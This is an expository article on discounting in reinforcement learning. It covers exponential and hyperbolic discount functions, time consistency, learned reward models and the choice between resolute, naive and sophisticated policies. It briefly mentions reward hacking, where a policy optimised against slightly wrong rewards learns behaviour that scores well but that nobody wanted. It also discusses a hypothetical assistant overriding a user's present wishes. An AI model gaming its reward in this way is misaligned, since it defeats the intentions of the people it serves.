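# Specifying and Learning Trade-offs Between Immediate and Delayed Rewards

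## Rewards, discounting and learned reward functions

An intertemporal trade-off is a choice between a benefit now and a different, usually larger, benefit later. People face such choices when they save, study or put off a holiday, and economists have written about them since the 1830s. The same choice arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system (the "agent") acts, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Before training starts, the designers have to decide how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one, usually by setting a single number called the discount factor. In many current systems, especially language models, the rewards also come from people's judgments instead of a programmer's formula, so the designers have to find out what people value and how much the timing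 matters to them.

### The discounted return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A reward function assigns a number to each step, with higher numbers being better. "Markov" means that the reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or the probabilities of different actions, in each situation.

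Training aims at a policy with a high return. The return adds up the rewards along a course of events, each with a weight that shrinks by a constant factor, gamma, per step:

G = r(0) + gamma·r(1) + gamma^2·r(2) + gamma^3·r(3) + …

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) sets out the standard definition, in which the value of a policy is the expected size of this sum over random outcomes.

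For example, an agent may have two actions in its starting state. "Take" gives 10 points immediately and ends the episode, while "Wait" gives nothing until step five, when it gives 15 points. The return is 10 for taking and 15·gamma^5 for waiting, so waiting is better exactly when gamma^5 exceeds 2/3, or when gamma is above about 0.92.

| gamma | Weight on a reward five steps away | 15 points in five steps, valued now | Best action | 1/(1 - gamma) |
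|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.47 | take | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 8.86 | take | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 11.61 | wait | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 14.26 | wait | 100 |

The last column is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead a discounted agent takes into account. It is the sum of the weights, 1 + gamma + gamma^2 + … = 1/(1 - gamma), so at gamma = 0.99 receiving one point per step forever is worth the same as 100 undiscounted points. The horizon is a rule of thumb with no exact cutoff, and at gamma = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37. Rewards well within the horizon are also discounted. At gamma = 0.9 the horizon is ten steps, but the best policy takes the 10 points even though the 15 points are only five steps away.

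A discount factor can also be interpreted only if the length of a time step is known. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced this kind of discounting in 1937, worked in continuous time. As Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, a benefit at time t then has weight e^(-πt), where π is a constant rate. If time is divided into steps of length L, the factor per step is e^(-πL), so shorter steps need a gamma closer to 1 to express the same time preference. A yearly factor of 0.95 is equivalent to a daily factor of 0.95^(1/365), or about 0.99986, and both give an effective horizon of about 20 years. Using 0.95 per day instead would give a reward one year away a weight of about seven billionths.

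This mistake is easy to make with language models because a step can be either a token (a word or piece of a word) or a turn. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats each token as one action. In work on agents that operate software, a step is often a whole turn, including a tool call and its result. With gamma = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a thousand-token answer is discounted to about 0.004 percent of its size at the first token, whereas the same gamma per turn leaves about 90 percent over ten turns.

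### Discounting as a preference

In economics, the discount factor describes how much a person values future utility relative to present utility. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) writes Samuelson's discounted-utility model as a sum over future periods, in which the utility of consumption k periods ahead has the weight (1/(1 + ρ))^k, where ρ is the person's discount rate. This is the discounted return with utility in place of reward and gamma = 1/(1 + ρ), so the flip in the toy case happens at a discount rate of about 8.4 percent per step.

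Samuelson's model combines all the psychological motives that affect saving into one parameter, ρ. John Rae, who began the study of the subject in 1834, had listed several separately: the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure. Frederick and colleagues restore part of this separation with two terms that a discount factor γ alone does not distinguish: "time discounting" covers any reason to care less about a later consequence, including the risk that it never comes, while "time preference" means favouring immediate utility over delayed utility as such.

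Fievet argues that Samuelson wanted to measure utility and that discounting was a by-product. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and he denied that the formula had any connection with welfare. Economists adopted it anyway because it was simple and, Frederick and colleagues think, because it resembled compound interest.

Firmer footing seemed to arrive with Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. He started from simple postulates about preferences over endless consumption programmes and showed that, for broad classes of programmes, impatience follows from them logically. His treatment had technical gaps (the axioms forced utility to be bounded, which he had not intended), and Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, closed them. In their version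 two axioms carry the intuition:

- *Stationarity.* If two programmes begin with the same first step, dropping that step and moving everything else forward by one leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone who takes 10 points now over 15 in five steps must also take 10 points at step one over 15 at step six.
- *Initial-tradeoff independence.* How a person trades today against tomorrow does not depend on what comes after tomorrow.

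If we also assume some continuity, a first period that matters, and conditions that stop the remote future from dominating, Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that the person's preferences fit a discounted sum with exactly one discount factor, gamma. In that sense, gamma is something to discover about her. Constant discounting also makes her preferences time-consistent, provided she keeps the same gamma from one date to the next. This means that, without new information, she ranks the same dated outcomes the same way whenever she is asked.

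All of this depends on whether people satisfy the axioms, and Koopmans did not argue that they do. Stationarity is the most doubtful axiom, because much of the evidence suggests that people discount hyperbolically, meaning that the weight they give a reward falls steeply over short delays and slowly over longer ones.

### Discounting as a setting

Reinforcement learning adopted the discounting formula but uses it for a different purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two cultures. Economists try to recover the objective from data, while engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute a good policy for it. To engineers, the discount factor gamma looks like another part of the method for computing that policy.

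The simplest use of discounting is to keep the sum of rewards finite. If a task never ends, a policy that earns one point per step and a policy that earns two both have infinite undiscounted returns, so comparing their returns does not show which is better. With a discount factor gamma below 1, rewards of at most 10 per step have a discounted sum of at most 10/(1 - gamma). Tasks that always end do not need discounting for this purpose.

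The other use concerns training. Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means they correct their estimate of a state's value towards the reward just received plus gamma times their own estimate for the next state. An error in the second estimate therefore carries over into the first, and more of it carries over when gamma is higher. If each update introduces an error of size e, the errors can accumulate to e/(1 - gamma), which is ten times e at gamma = 0.9 and a hundred times e at 0.99. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this as a cause of instability at high discount factors, and adds that a long planning horizon raises the risk of overfitting, meaning that the policy fits accidents of the training data. On overfitting, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several bootstrapping methods,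 lowering gamma is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the quantity that the algorithm minimises, much as statisticians penalise complicated models when data are scarce. How much this helps depends on properties of the data, including their amount and distribution.

Engineers tune the discount factor, gamma. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports better learning when gamma starts low and rises during training. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), on tracing nerve fibres in brain scans, puts the usual range at 0.9 to 0.99, but its own search over settings mostly picked values from 0.5 to 0.85, which are effective horizons of two to seven steps. In *AdaGamma* (2026), the algorithm learns a separate gamma for each state as it trains, and much of the work goes into keeping the learned discount from destabilising the rest of training. None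 of these values measures anyone's preferences. Ideally the discount factor comes from the task, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, yet practitioners lower it for stability even when the objective includes no discounting.

Some researchers would rather drop discounting for tasks that never end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that when an agent has to approximate, as any large system does, discounting does not identify a best policy. One policy may do better from some states and another from others, and discounting does not specify how to weigh the states. The paper recommends maximising average reward per step. Pitis objects instead that nobody had ever established that a fixed gamma is a suitable model of human preferences. The field adopted it because it was practical.

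### When one number does both jobs

In the toy case, if the system's owner wants as many points as possible, the right choice is to wait. But if training is unstable at gamma = 0.99 and an engineer lowers gamma to 0.9, the best policy under the new discount takes the 10 points instead of waiting. The reward function is correct and the algorithm works as intended, but the engineer has changed the objective while trying to fix the training.

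*Reward Tweaking* (2020) calls this threshold the critical discount factor, the smallest gamma at which solving the discounted task still gives the highest undiscounted total. In this example it is 0.92. The threshold depends on the delays in the task, so no default is safe. If the 15 points were fifty steps away, it would be about 0.992, above the popular 0.99. The loss can also be large, since policies that are optimal at a small gamma can be very poor when judged by a large one, as *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) points out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found in one set of experiments that larger discount factors eased the trouble with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

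Language model training mostly avoids the conflict for now by not discounting. Yang and colleagues note that gamma is commonly 1 in this field because every response has finite length. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers the better argument that, because the reward applies to the response as a whole, there is no principled reason to count some tokens less than others. It also predicts that discounting will matter again as models take real multi-step actions, and experiments have already shown some of its effects.

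A gamma slightly below 1 is a sensible choice when designers want a task done quickly. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 with "larger" or "smaller" as feedback, and a lower gamma pushed it towards binary search, the fastest strategy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports shorter answers at the same average accuracy, though heavier discounting favours short answers even when that means fewer correct ones.

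Discounting may also have hurt performance in *ProCredit*, where Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks across simulated phone and computer applications. One comparison method, GiGPO, used a default gamma of 0.95 per turn, so a success forty turns later counts for about 0.13 at the first turn. Presumably nobody chose that default in order to give long tasks less weight. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57 percent of the standard test tasks and 41 percent of the harder ones, against 75 and 67 percent for a simpler method that used only final success as its reward. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to discounting, which they say shortened the attempts and made the model fail at hard tasks. Undiscounted returns did better at all three model sizes.

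One can instead try to fix the problem by changing the rewards. At gamma = 0.9, raising the delayed prize from 15 to 17 points makes waiting best again, and *Reward Tweaking* searches for substitute rewards of this sort. But the 17 is now a correction for the discount factor and no longer measures what the prize is worth, so the reward function and its discounting rule have to be used together. If a second team trains on the same rewards with gamma = 1 and the environment offers 16 points immediately, the best policy will turn down 16 points for a prize really worth 15.

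### Learning the reward function from people

The rewards of 10 and 15 used so far were given. For most things people want from an AI system, nobody can write down such numbers, so developers instead fit a learned reward function to data about people, such as their choices, ratings or observed behaviour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to language models at scale with InstructGPT in 2022.

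As Yang and colleagues describe the process, annotators mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. They usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^(-(score of A - score of B))). This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A scores one point higher. Once the scores fit the comparisons, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This stage uses no new human judgments unless the developers collect more comparisons.

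Timing complicates the fitting step. Suppose a person is exactly indifferent between 10 points now and 15 in five steps. Her answer is consistent with a gamma of 0.92 if she values points at face value, and with a gamma of 0.99 if she values 15 points only 1.05 times as much as 10. In a 1982 result that Fievet discusses, Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein showed more generally that many discount rates can represent the same preferences over dated outcomes, each with its own matching utility function. Developers who assume the wrong gamma will still fit her answer, but with the wrong reward function, which may mispredict her next choice.

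Developers therefore face three questions. The first is which discounting rule to specify, since a single gamma may be too crude to represent people's preferences. The second is how to learn the rule from people, whose answers mix how much they value an outcome with when they would receive it. The third is whether the rule still produces the intended behaviour after optimisation, since a policy trained hard against slightly wrong rewards can learn behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted (reward hacking).

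## Hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounting

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has the weight d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), so how much one more step of delay reduces the weight depends on when that step comes. With k = 1, delaying a reward from now to the next step halves its weight, while delaying it from step nine to step ten only multiplies its weight by 10/11.

This can make a person change her mind simply because time has passed. In the earlier choice between 10 points and 15 points five steps later, with k = 1, if the 10 points are available now, they are worth 10 and the 15 points are worth 15/6 = 2.5, so she takes the 10. If the 10 points are 20 steps away, they are worth 10/21, or about 0.48, and the 15 points are worth 15/26, or about 0.58, so she plans to wait. The two options are worth the same when the 10 points are nine steps away, and after that she prefers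 the 10. Economists call this a preference reversal. A designer who wants a system to act on such preferences has to decide which of the two rankings the system should follow.

### Why only exponential discounting is time-consistent

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that only exponential discounting avoids these reversals in all cases, provided the person applies the same discount function afresh at every moment. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) explains the result using the rate at which someone would trade consumption at one future date for consumption at another, which is the ratio of the two dates' discount weights. Under exponential discounting, the ratio for dates five steps apart is gamma^5, however near or far the dates are. Under any other discount function, the ratio for some pair of dates changes as they approach, so the ranking of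 some pair of rewards flips.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this to agents whose discount function changes with age, and published a journal version in 2014. Write d_k(t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward arriving at date t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant α_k such that

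d_k(t) = α_k·d_1(t) for every date t from k onwards.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant does not change which plan scores highest, which proves one direction. For the other direction, rewards at dates t1 and t2 can be sized so that the agent is indifferent between them at time 1. If the ratio of the two weights is different at time k, the agent is not indifferent then, and a slight change to one reward can make it strictly prefer one reward at time 1 and the other at time k.

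Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If the weight depends only on the delay, then d_2(t+1) = d_1(t). By the theorem, d_2(t+1) = α·d_1(t+1), so each weight is 1/α times the one before it. This is exponential discounting with gamma = 1/α.

The theorem also allows weights tied to fixed calendar dates. For example, an agent is time-consistent if it counts every reward before 31 December in full and ignores everything afterwards. An agent that always counts only the next two steps is time-inconsistent, and Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which such an agent never collects a reward. At each step, it can collect the available reward and stop, or continue without a reward to the next step, where a larger one is available. The rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, and so on. A larger reward is always one step ahead, within the agent's two-step window, so it continues forever. An exponential discounter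 with gamma = 0.9 continues twice and takes the 3/4.

Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use a moving window of this kind. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this. They also prove that the agent's loss is bounded by how much its discount weights shift over time, so small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in gamma, do limited damage.

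### The gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of a reversal in a task with several steps. A person can buy a gym membership (reward -1) or go home (0). If she buys it, she can exercise (-16) or go home (0). If she exercises, she enjoys the benefits (30) at the next step. She discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

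| Plan | Value at the start | Value once she has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | no longer available |
| Join, then go home | -1 | 0 |
| Join, exercise, enjoy the benefits | -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | -16 + 30/2 = -1 |

At the start, joining and exercising is the best plan, but once she has paid for the membership, going home is better. Exercising is worthwhile only if the weight on the benefits is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the weight on the effort. The ratio of the two weights is (1/3)/(1/2) ≈ 0.67 at the start but only 0.5 at the gym.

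For an exponential discounter, the ratio is gamma on both occasions. If gamma is above about 0.59, she joins and exercises. If it is between 0.53 and 0.59, she would use a free membership but will not pay for one, and below 0.53 she would not use even a free one. No value of gamma makes her pay for a membership and leave it unused.

### Three versions of the optimal policy

Once preferences shift over time, "the best policy" is ambiguous, and Skalse and Abate define three candidates.

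- A *resolute* policy maximises the return as calculated from the start, and keeps to the original weights throughout.
- A *naive* policy works out, at every step, the plan that looks best from that step, and takes its first action. It ignores the possibility that it will drop the plan later.
- A *sophisticated* policy takes the action that is best now, given what the same policy will really do afterwards.

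| Policy | Behaviour in the gym example | Value judged from the start | Undiscounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | joins and exercises | 1 | 13 |
| Naive | joins, then goes home | -1 | -1 |
| Sophisticated | goes straight home | 0 | 0 |

Skalse and Abate prove that the three definitions coincide under exponential discounting, where each gives the ordinary optimal policy. Engineers who use a single gamma therefore don't need to choose among the definitions.

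The sophisticated policy comes from reasoning backwards. Once at the gym she will go home, so joining leads to -1 and not joining leads to 0. Lattimore and Hutter treat the problem as a game in which the decision-maker at each step is a separate player, and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating at any point. *Being serious about non-commitment* takes the same approach to continuous time, and compares the players to traders in perfect competition, each too small to affect prices.

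A task can have several such equilibria. For example, the agent with the two-step window should continue now if it will stop at the next step, because 2/3 is more than 1/2. If it will not stop at the next step, it should stop now, because anything later lies outside the window. Stopping at every odd step and stopping at every even step are therefore both sophisticated policies, but the first earns 1/2 and the second earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

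Skalse and Abate show that all three kinds of policy exist in any task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps. However, a resolute policy may need to keep track of time, because the right action in a given state can depend on how long the agent took to get there.

### Which policy should an assistant follow?

Suppose someone with these preferences asks an AI assistant to manage her calendar and subscriptions. The formal results do not determine which policy the assistant should use, and Skalse and Abate leave open even which of the three best describes people.

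The resolute policy does best of the three by her own judgment of the whole plan, made before she faced the effort. People who ask a friend to drag them to the gym want something like this. But the policy depends heavily on an arbitrary starting date. If she had first switched the assistant on at the gym door, the resolute policy would be to take her home. A resolute assistant also has to act against her present wishes. In the model, she changes her mind only because of the discount function, but a real person may want to go home because she has hurt her knee. An assistant that cannot tell these cases apart will sometimes override a good reason to go home.

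A naive assistant never overrules her and doesn't need to forecast what she will want later. This works for one-off choices, but in plans with several steps it can waste her money on a membership she doesn't use, an outcome she never prefers to simply staying at home. Lattimore and Hutter describe the naive policy as the one an agent follows if it believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is time-consistent. Developers can implement this policy by accident if they recompute the best hyperbolic plan at every step.

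A sophisticated assistant does not start plans that the user will later abandon, so it does not have to force her to finish them. But it rejects some plans that she values at the start. It also has to predict how her preferences will change, and if it wrongly predicts that she will abandon a plan, it talks her out of something she would have finished.

The sophisticated policy still seems the best default, because it leaves her in charge and its mistakes usually do little harm. The assistant can also offer her a way to commit herself in advance. Suppose she agrees to forfeit 2 points if she joins and then goes home. At the gym, leaving is now worth -2 and exercising -1, so she exercises. The sophisticated policy becomes to join and exercise, with a value of 1 at the start, and she never loses the 2 points. She has chosen this commitment and can still leave for a known penalty. Resolute behaviour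 makes sense where she has explicitly asked for it in this way.

A designer could instead treat the user's hyperbolic choices as a weakness and have the assistant plan with an exponential discount function. Someone then has to choose gamma for the user, whose reward function may also be hard to infer. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter is in general not enough to identify the best exponential policy.

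### Hyperbolic discounting as an average of exponentials

Standard algorithms cannot use a hyperbolic discount function directly, because bootstrapping multiplies the next state's value by a single gamma. In the gym example, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth -1 at the gym but contributes -8 + 10 = 2 to the value at the start, and multiplying -1 by a positive gamma cannot give 2.

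Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, get around this by writing the hyperbola as an average of exponential curves. For k = 1, the average of gamma^t over all gammas between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t). For other values of k, each gamma needs the weight w(gamma) = (1/k)·gamma^(1/k - 1). Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

∫ w(gamma)·gamma^t dgamma = (1/k)·∫ gamma^(1/k + t - 1) dgamma = (1/k)·1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

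At t = 0 this equals 1, so the weights sum to 1 and the result is a weighted average. With k = 0.05 the weight function is 20·gamma^19, so nearly all the weight is on gammas close to 1. The curve falls quickly over short delays because the terms with low gammas shrink fast. Over long delays those terms contribute almost nothing, and the remaining terms, which have higher gammas, shrink slowly.

Since a return is a weighted sum of rewards, the same averaging works for the value of a policy. For a given gamma, joining and exercising is worth -1 - 16·gamma + 30·gamma^2. The average over all gammas is -1 - 8 + 10 = 1, as before. Once at the gym, exercising is worth -16 + 30·gamma, which averages to -1. An algorithm can therefore learn a separate value function for each of many gammas by ordinary bootstrapping, and average their values when it acts.

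In practice Fedus and colleagues use a finite set of gammas and replace the integral with a sum:

hyperbolic value ≈ Σ (gamma_(i+1) - gamma_i)·w(gamma_i)·Q_i

Here Q_i is the value of the action under gamma_i. One neural network supplies all the values, with a small output layer for each gamma, so the extra computation is modest. The gammas are spaced more closely near 1, and the largest is capped for stability. The cap makes the approximate curve fall too fast at very long delays. Changing the weights on the Q_i gives other discount functions.

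The averaging is exact only if all the value functions describe the same policy. If each one is computed for the policy that is best under its own discount factor, those with low discount factors are based on leaving the gym and those with high discount factors are based on exercising. The average value of joining is then about 1.76, which no single policy achieves, instead of 1.

Fedus and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games by adding it to Rainbow, a strong existing agent. The combined agent outperformed Rainbow alone in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned all the value functions and acted on only one, which used exponential discounting, did about as well. The gain seems to come from the extra predictions, which help the network learn a better description of the game, so the Atari results are not evidence that choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting helps.

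Researchers have since used the same method to avoid choosing a horizon. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, learn averaging weights that vary by state. The best horizon differs across their three small grid tasks. It is 16 to 32 steps for gathering scattered items, and 128 for a task with a large prize that disappears after a time limit. As the tasks changed, their agent kept earning 36 to 40 points out of about 40. The results varied between runs, and in five runs of the last task the agent put most of the weight on discount factors that do badly on their own. The weights are fitted to undiscounted reward, so they are a training device and do not represent anyone's time preference.

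### Uncertainty about when a task will end

The weights on the different gammas can also represent beliefs about the risk that the task ends before a reward arrives. Suppose an agent does not care about delay as such. If it knows that the task continues with probability gamma at each step, a reward t steps away arrives with probability gamma^t, so the agent should discount exponentially. If it does not know gamma, it should average gamma^t over the values it considers possible, weighted by their probability. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a natural belief about the rate of risk, an exponential distribution with mean k, gives exactly the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + kt).

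Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a broader family of beliefs, in which the chance of the task lasting until time t is

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a.

The ordinary hyperbola has a = 1 and b = 1/k. If the task is still running at time t, the expected rate of risk has fallen to a/(b + t), because surviving so far is evidence that the risk is low. The agent should therefore weight a reward at a later time u by S(u)/S(t), the chance of reaching u given that it has reached t.

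This removes the reversal in the gym example. Suppose d(t) = 1/(1 + t) reflects her uncertainty about whether the gym will close down. When she arrives and finds it open, the chance that it lasts one more step is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Exercising is then worth -16 + 20 = 4, so she goes ahead as planned, because she had already accounted for what she would learn by getting there when she made the plan. The earlier reversal happened because she restarted the discount function at the gym as if she had learned nothing.

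So a designer needs to know why someone discounts hyperbolically. If the reason is an uncertain risk, the resolute policy is correct. If their impatience starts afresh each day, their earlier and later wishes genuinely conflict.

In one simulation by Schultheis and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between spending its income and investing it. It spends at first, when the risk of termination may be high, and later switches to investing. This is the opposite of the familiar example of hyperbolic discounting, in which someone plans to be patient but gives in as the temptation gets closer. With exponential discounting, the agent's policy does not change over time.

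Fedus and colleagues tested their method on a simpler problem with an unknown risk. The agent chooses one of several paths, where longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to the risk for longer. With the right k, hyperbolic discounting predicted the paths' values with an average squared error of 0.002. Every fixed gamma they tried had an error above 0.5, though gamma = 0.975 still picked the best path. When the risk was drawn from a uniform distribution instead, the error was 0.235 for hyperbolic discounting and 0.266 for gamma = 0.975. A well-tuned gamma may be good enough if the agent makes only one kind of decision.

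### Planning with a clock

Schultheis and colleagues point out that the policy in the 2019 method does not change with time. It restarts the discount function at every step, much as the naive policy does. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, call this theoretically incoherent, because the policy need not be optimal for any fixed objective. They let the value depend on the time as well as the state:

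Q_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)]·max Q_(t+1)(s', a')

Here s' is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a'. This is ordinary bootstrapping with a discount factor that changes on a fixed schedule. In the gym example, the factor is 1/2 for the first step and 2/3 for the second. Working backwards gives exercising a value of -16 + (2/3)·30 = 4 and joining a value of -1 + (1/2)·4 = 1. The result is the resolute policy, which Moghimi and colleagues say assumes the agent commits in advance.

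The method of many value functions needs only a small change. At time t, each gamma's weight is multiplied by gamma^t and the weights are rescaled, so the value functions with lower gammas gradually drop out of the average. On 39 of 50 Atari games, this agent beat the version that restarts its discount function at every step, and the median improvement was 18 percent. Moghimi and colleagues ran each game only three times, with a fifth of the usual training. They also found that giving the older agent the time as an input did not eliminate the difference. Part of the gain may still come from giving delayed rewards more weight, since the new agent discounts less and less steeply as a game goes on, while the older one returns to steep discounting at every step.

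Endless tasks are a problem for all of these methods. A reward of one point per step forever has a hyperbolic value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, so the ordinary hyperbola has no finite effective horizon. Schultheis and colleagues prove that bounded rewards give a finite value if the exponent a is above 1. Moghimi and colleagues suggest capping the one-step discount factor below 1, so that the curve is hyperbolic at first and exponential later.

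### Separating impatience from caution

Treating the discount function as a survival probability accounts only for the risk that a reward never arrives. People also differ in how much they mind uncertainty about a reward's size. Moghimi and colleagues let a designer specify this attitude to risk separately from the discount function.

They illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent must commit to one of six targets at increasing distances. The fourth target always pays 20, and each of the others pays one of two equally likely amounts. They compare exponential discounting at gamma = 0.8 with hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, for agents with three attitudes to risk.

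| Attitude to risk | Best target with gamma = 0.8 | Best target with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | second (70 or 0) | first (40 or 0) |
| Moderately averse | third (40 or 10) | fifth (70 or 20) |
| Strongly averse | fourth (20 for certain) | sixth (40 or 30) |

All six best targets are different. Switching to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but makes both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one, so a single number for patience cannot describe both responses. The hyperbolic one-step factor starts at 0.5 and passes 0.8 after four steps, so early delays reduce a reward's value more than under gamma = 0.8, and later delays reduce it less. The risk-neutral agent therefore takes the nearby gamble. A risk-averse agent already places a low value on that gamble, and the last few steps to a safer prize reduce the prize's value only slightly.

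To optimise such preferences, the algorithm learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. It also keeps a running total of rewards, because a risk-averse agent's next choice can depend on what it has already collected. When the final step is known, the algorithm works backwards from it. For endless tasks, Moghimi and colleagues show that the agent can eventually switch to an ordinary risk-neutral policy with exponential discounting. By then, the remaining rewards carry so little weight that a smooth risk preference hardly affects the choice. For one standard measure of risk aversion, β, the loss from switching is at most β·Δ^2·D^2/8, where Δ is the range of the rewards and D is the total discount weight left after the switch.

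In another of their simulations, an investor can pay for one goal halfway through and a more expensive one at the end. When the later goal is worth twice as much, a risk-neutral investor who discounts hyperbolically is much more likely to buy the early goal than one who discounts exponentially. Strongly risk-averse investors tend to buy the early goal either way, so an observer could easily mistake their risk aversion for impatience.

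## Different discount factors for different goals and people

Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward by how far away it is. The weight could also depend on what the agent does in the meantime, or on which goal the reward serves. Someone might care almost as much about her health next year as about her health today, but hardly at all about next year's parties. An AI system that serves her has to combine the two goals, and a system that serves several people also has to combine their different degrees of patience.

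### Discounting that depends on the state and action

Pitis doubted in 2019 that a fixed gamma suits human preferences, and also worked out which discounting rules a rational agent could follow. The agent in this theory compares prospects, each consisting of a starting state and the policy the agent will follow from there. Completed trajectories would be easier to show to people, but they leave out risks the agent ran. For example, a recording of a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody does not show what she would have done if a lorry had appeared.

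Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the date or on earlier history, and adds seven axioms:

- *Asymmetry.* The agent never strictly prefers A to B and also B to A.
- *Negative transitivity.* If A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C.
- *Independence.* If A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C.
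- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- *Irrelevance of unrealisable actions.* Two policies that lead to the same behaviour from a given state are equally good there, whatever they prescribe for situations that never arise.
- *Dynamic consistency.* The agent ranks plans for the next step onwards the same way just before it takes an action and just after.
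- *Horizon continuity.* If the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent that satisfies the first four axioms values every gamble at its expected utility. The agent's utility scale is unique except for its zero and unit, which are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

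Now take one state and one action. Just before the action, the agent has a utility scale for the plans it might follow afterwards, and just after the action it has another. By dynamic consistency, both scales put all plans, and all gambles between plans, in the same order. They can therefore differ only in their zero and their unit, which means that

V(s, a, then the plan) = R(s, a) + gamma(s, a)·(expected V of the next state under the plan).

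R(s, a), the shift in the zero, acts as the reward, and Gamma(s, a), the ratio of the units, acts as the discount factor. The argument covers one state and action at a time, and none of the axioms requires the discount factor to be the same for every state and action. Horizon continuity only requires that later rewards eventually stop mattering.

Pitis gives an example of preferences that satisfy all seven axioms but fit no fixed gamma. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one path at a time but cannot climb back up.

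| Plan | Utility | Value with gamma = 0.9 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, stay one step, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump to middle, then to low | 70 | 70 |
| High path, stay one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | -30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | -20 |

For the last column, Pitis chose rewards that reproduce the first five utilities. Those rewards also determine the values of the last two plans, which are wrong and in the wrong order. Changing gamma doesn't correct the order. To match the utilities of the two plans that wait one step, the reward must be 70 - 80·gamma for each step along the middle path and 60 - 70·gamma for each step along the high path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 - 10·gamma per step, which is positive for every gamma below 1, so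 an agent with a fixed gamma always ranks the middle path forever above the high path forever.

All seven utilities fit if gamma is 0.5 for a step along the high path, 0.875 for a step along the middle path and 0.9 for every other action. Pitis made the utilities up, so the example shows that such preferences are coherent but doesn't show that anyone has them. Varying the discount factor also has ordinary uses, such as setting it to zero to mark the end of a task. An action that takes an hour should presumably also have a smaller factor than one that takes a minute.

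The discount factor can exceed 1. Suppose an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half the time, and gamma for this action is 1.2. If the agent keeps trying until it slips and then jumps to the low path, the value of this policy is V = 25 + 1.2·(V/2 + 80/2), so V = 182.5. The value is finite because the agent is certain to slip eventually.

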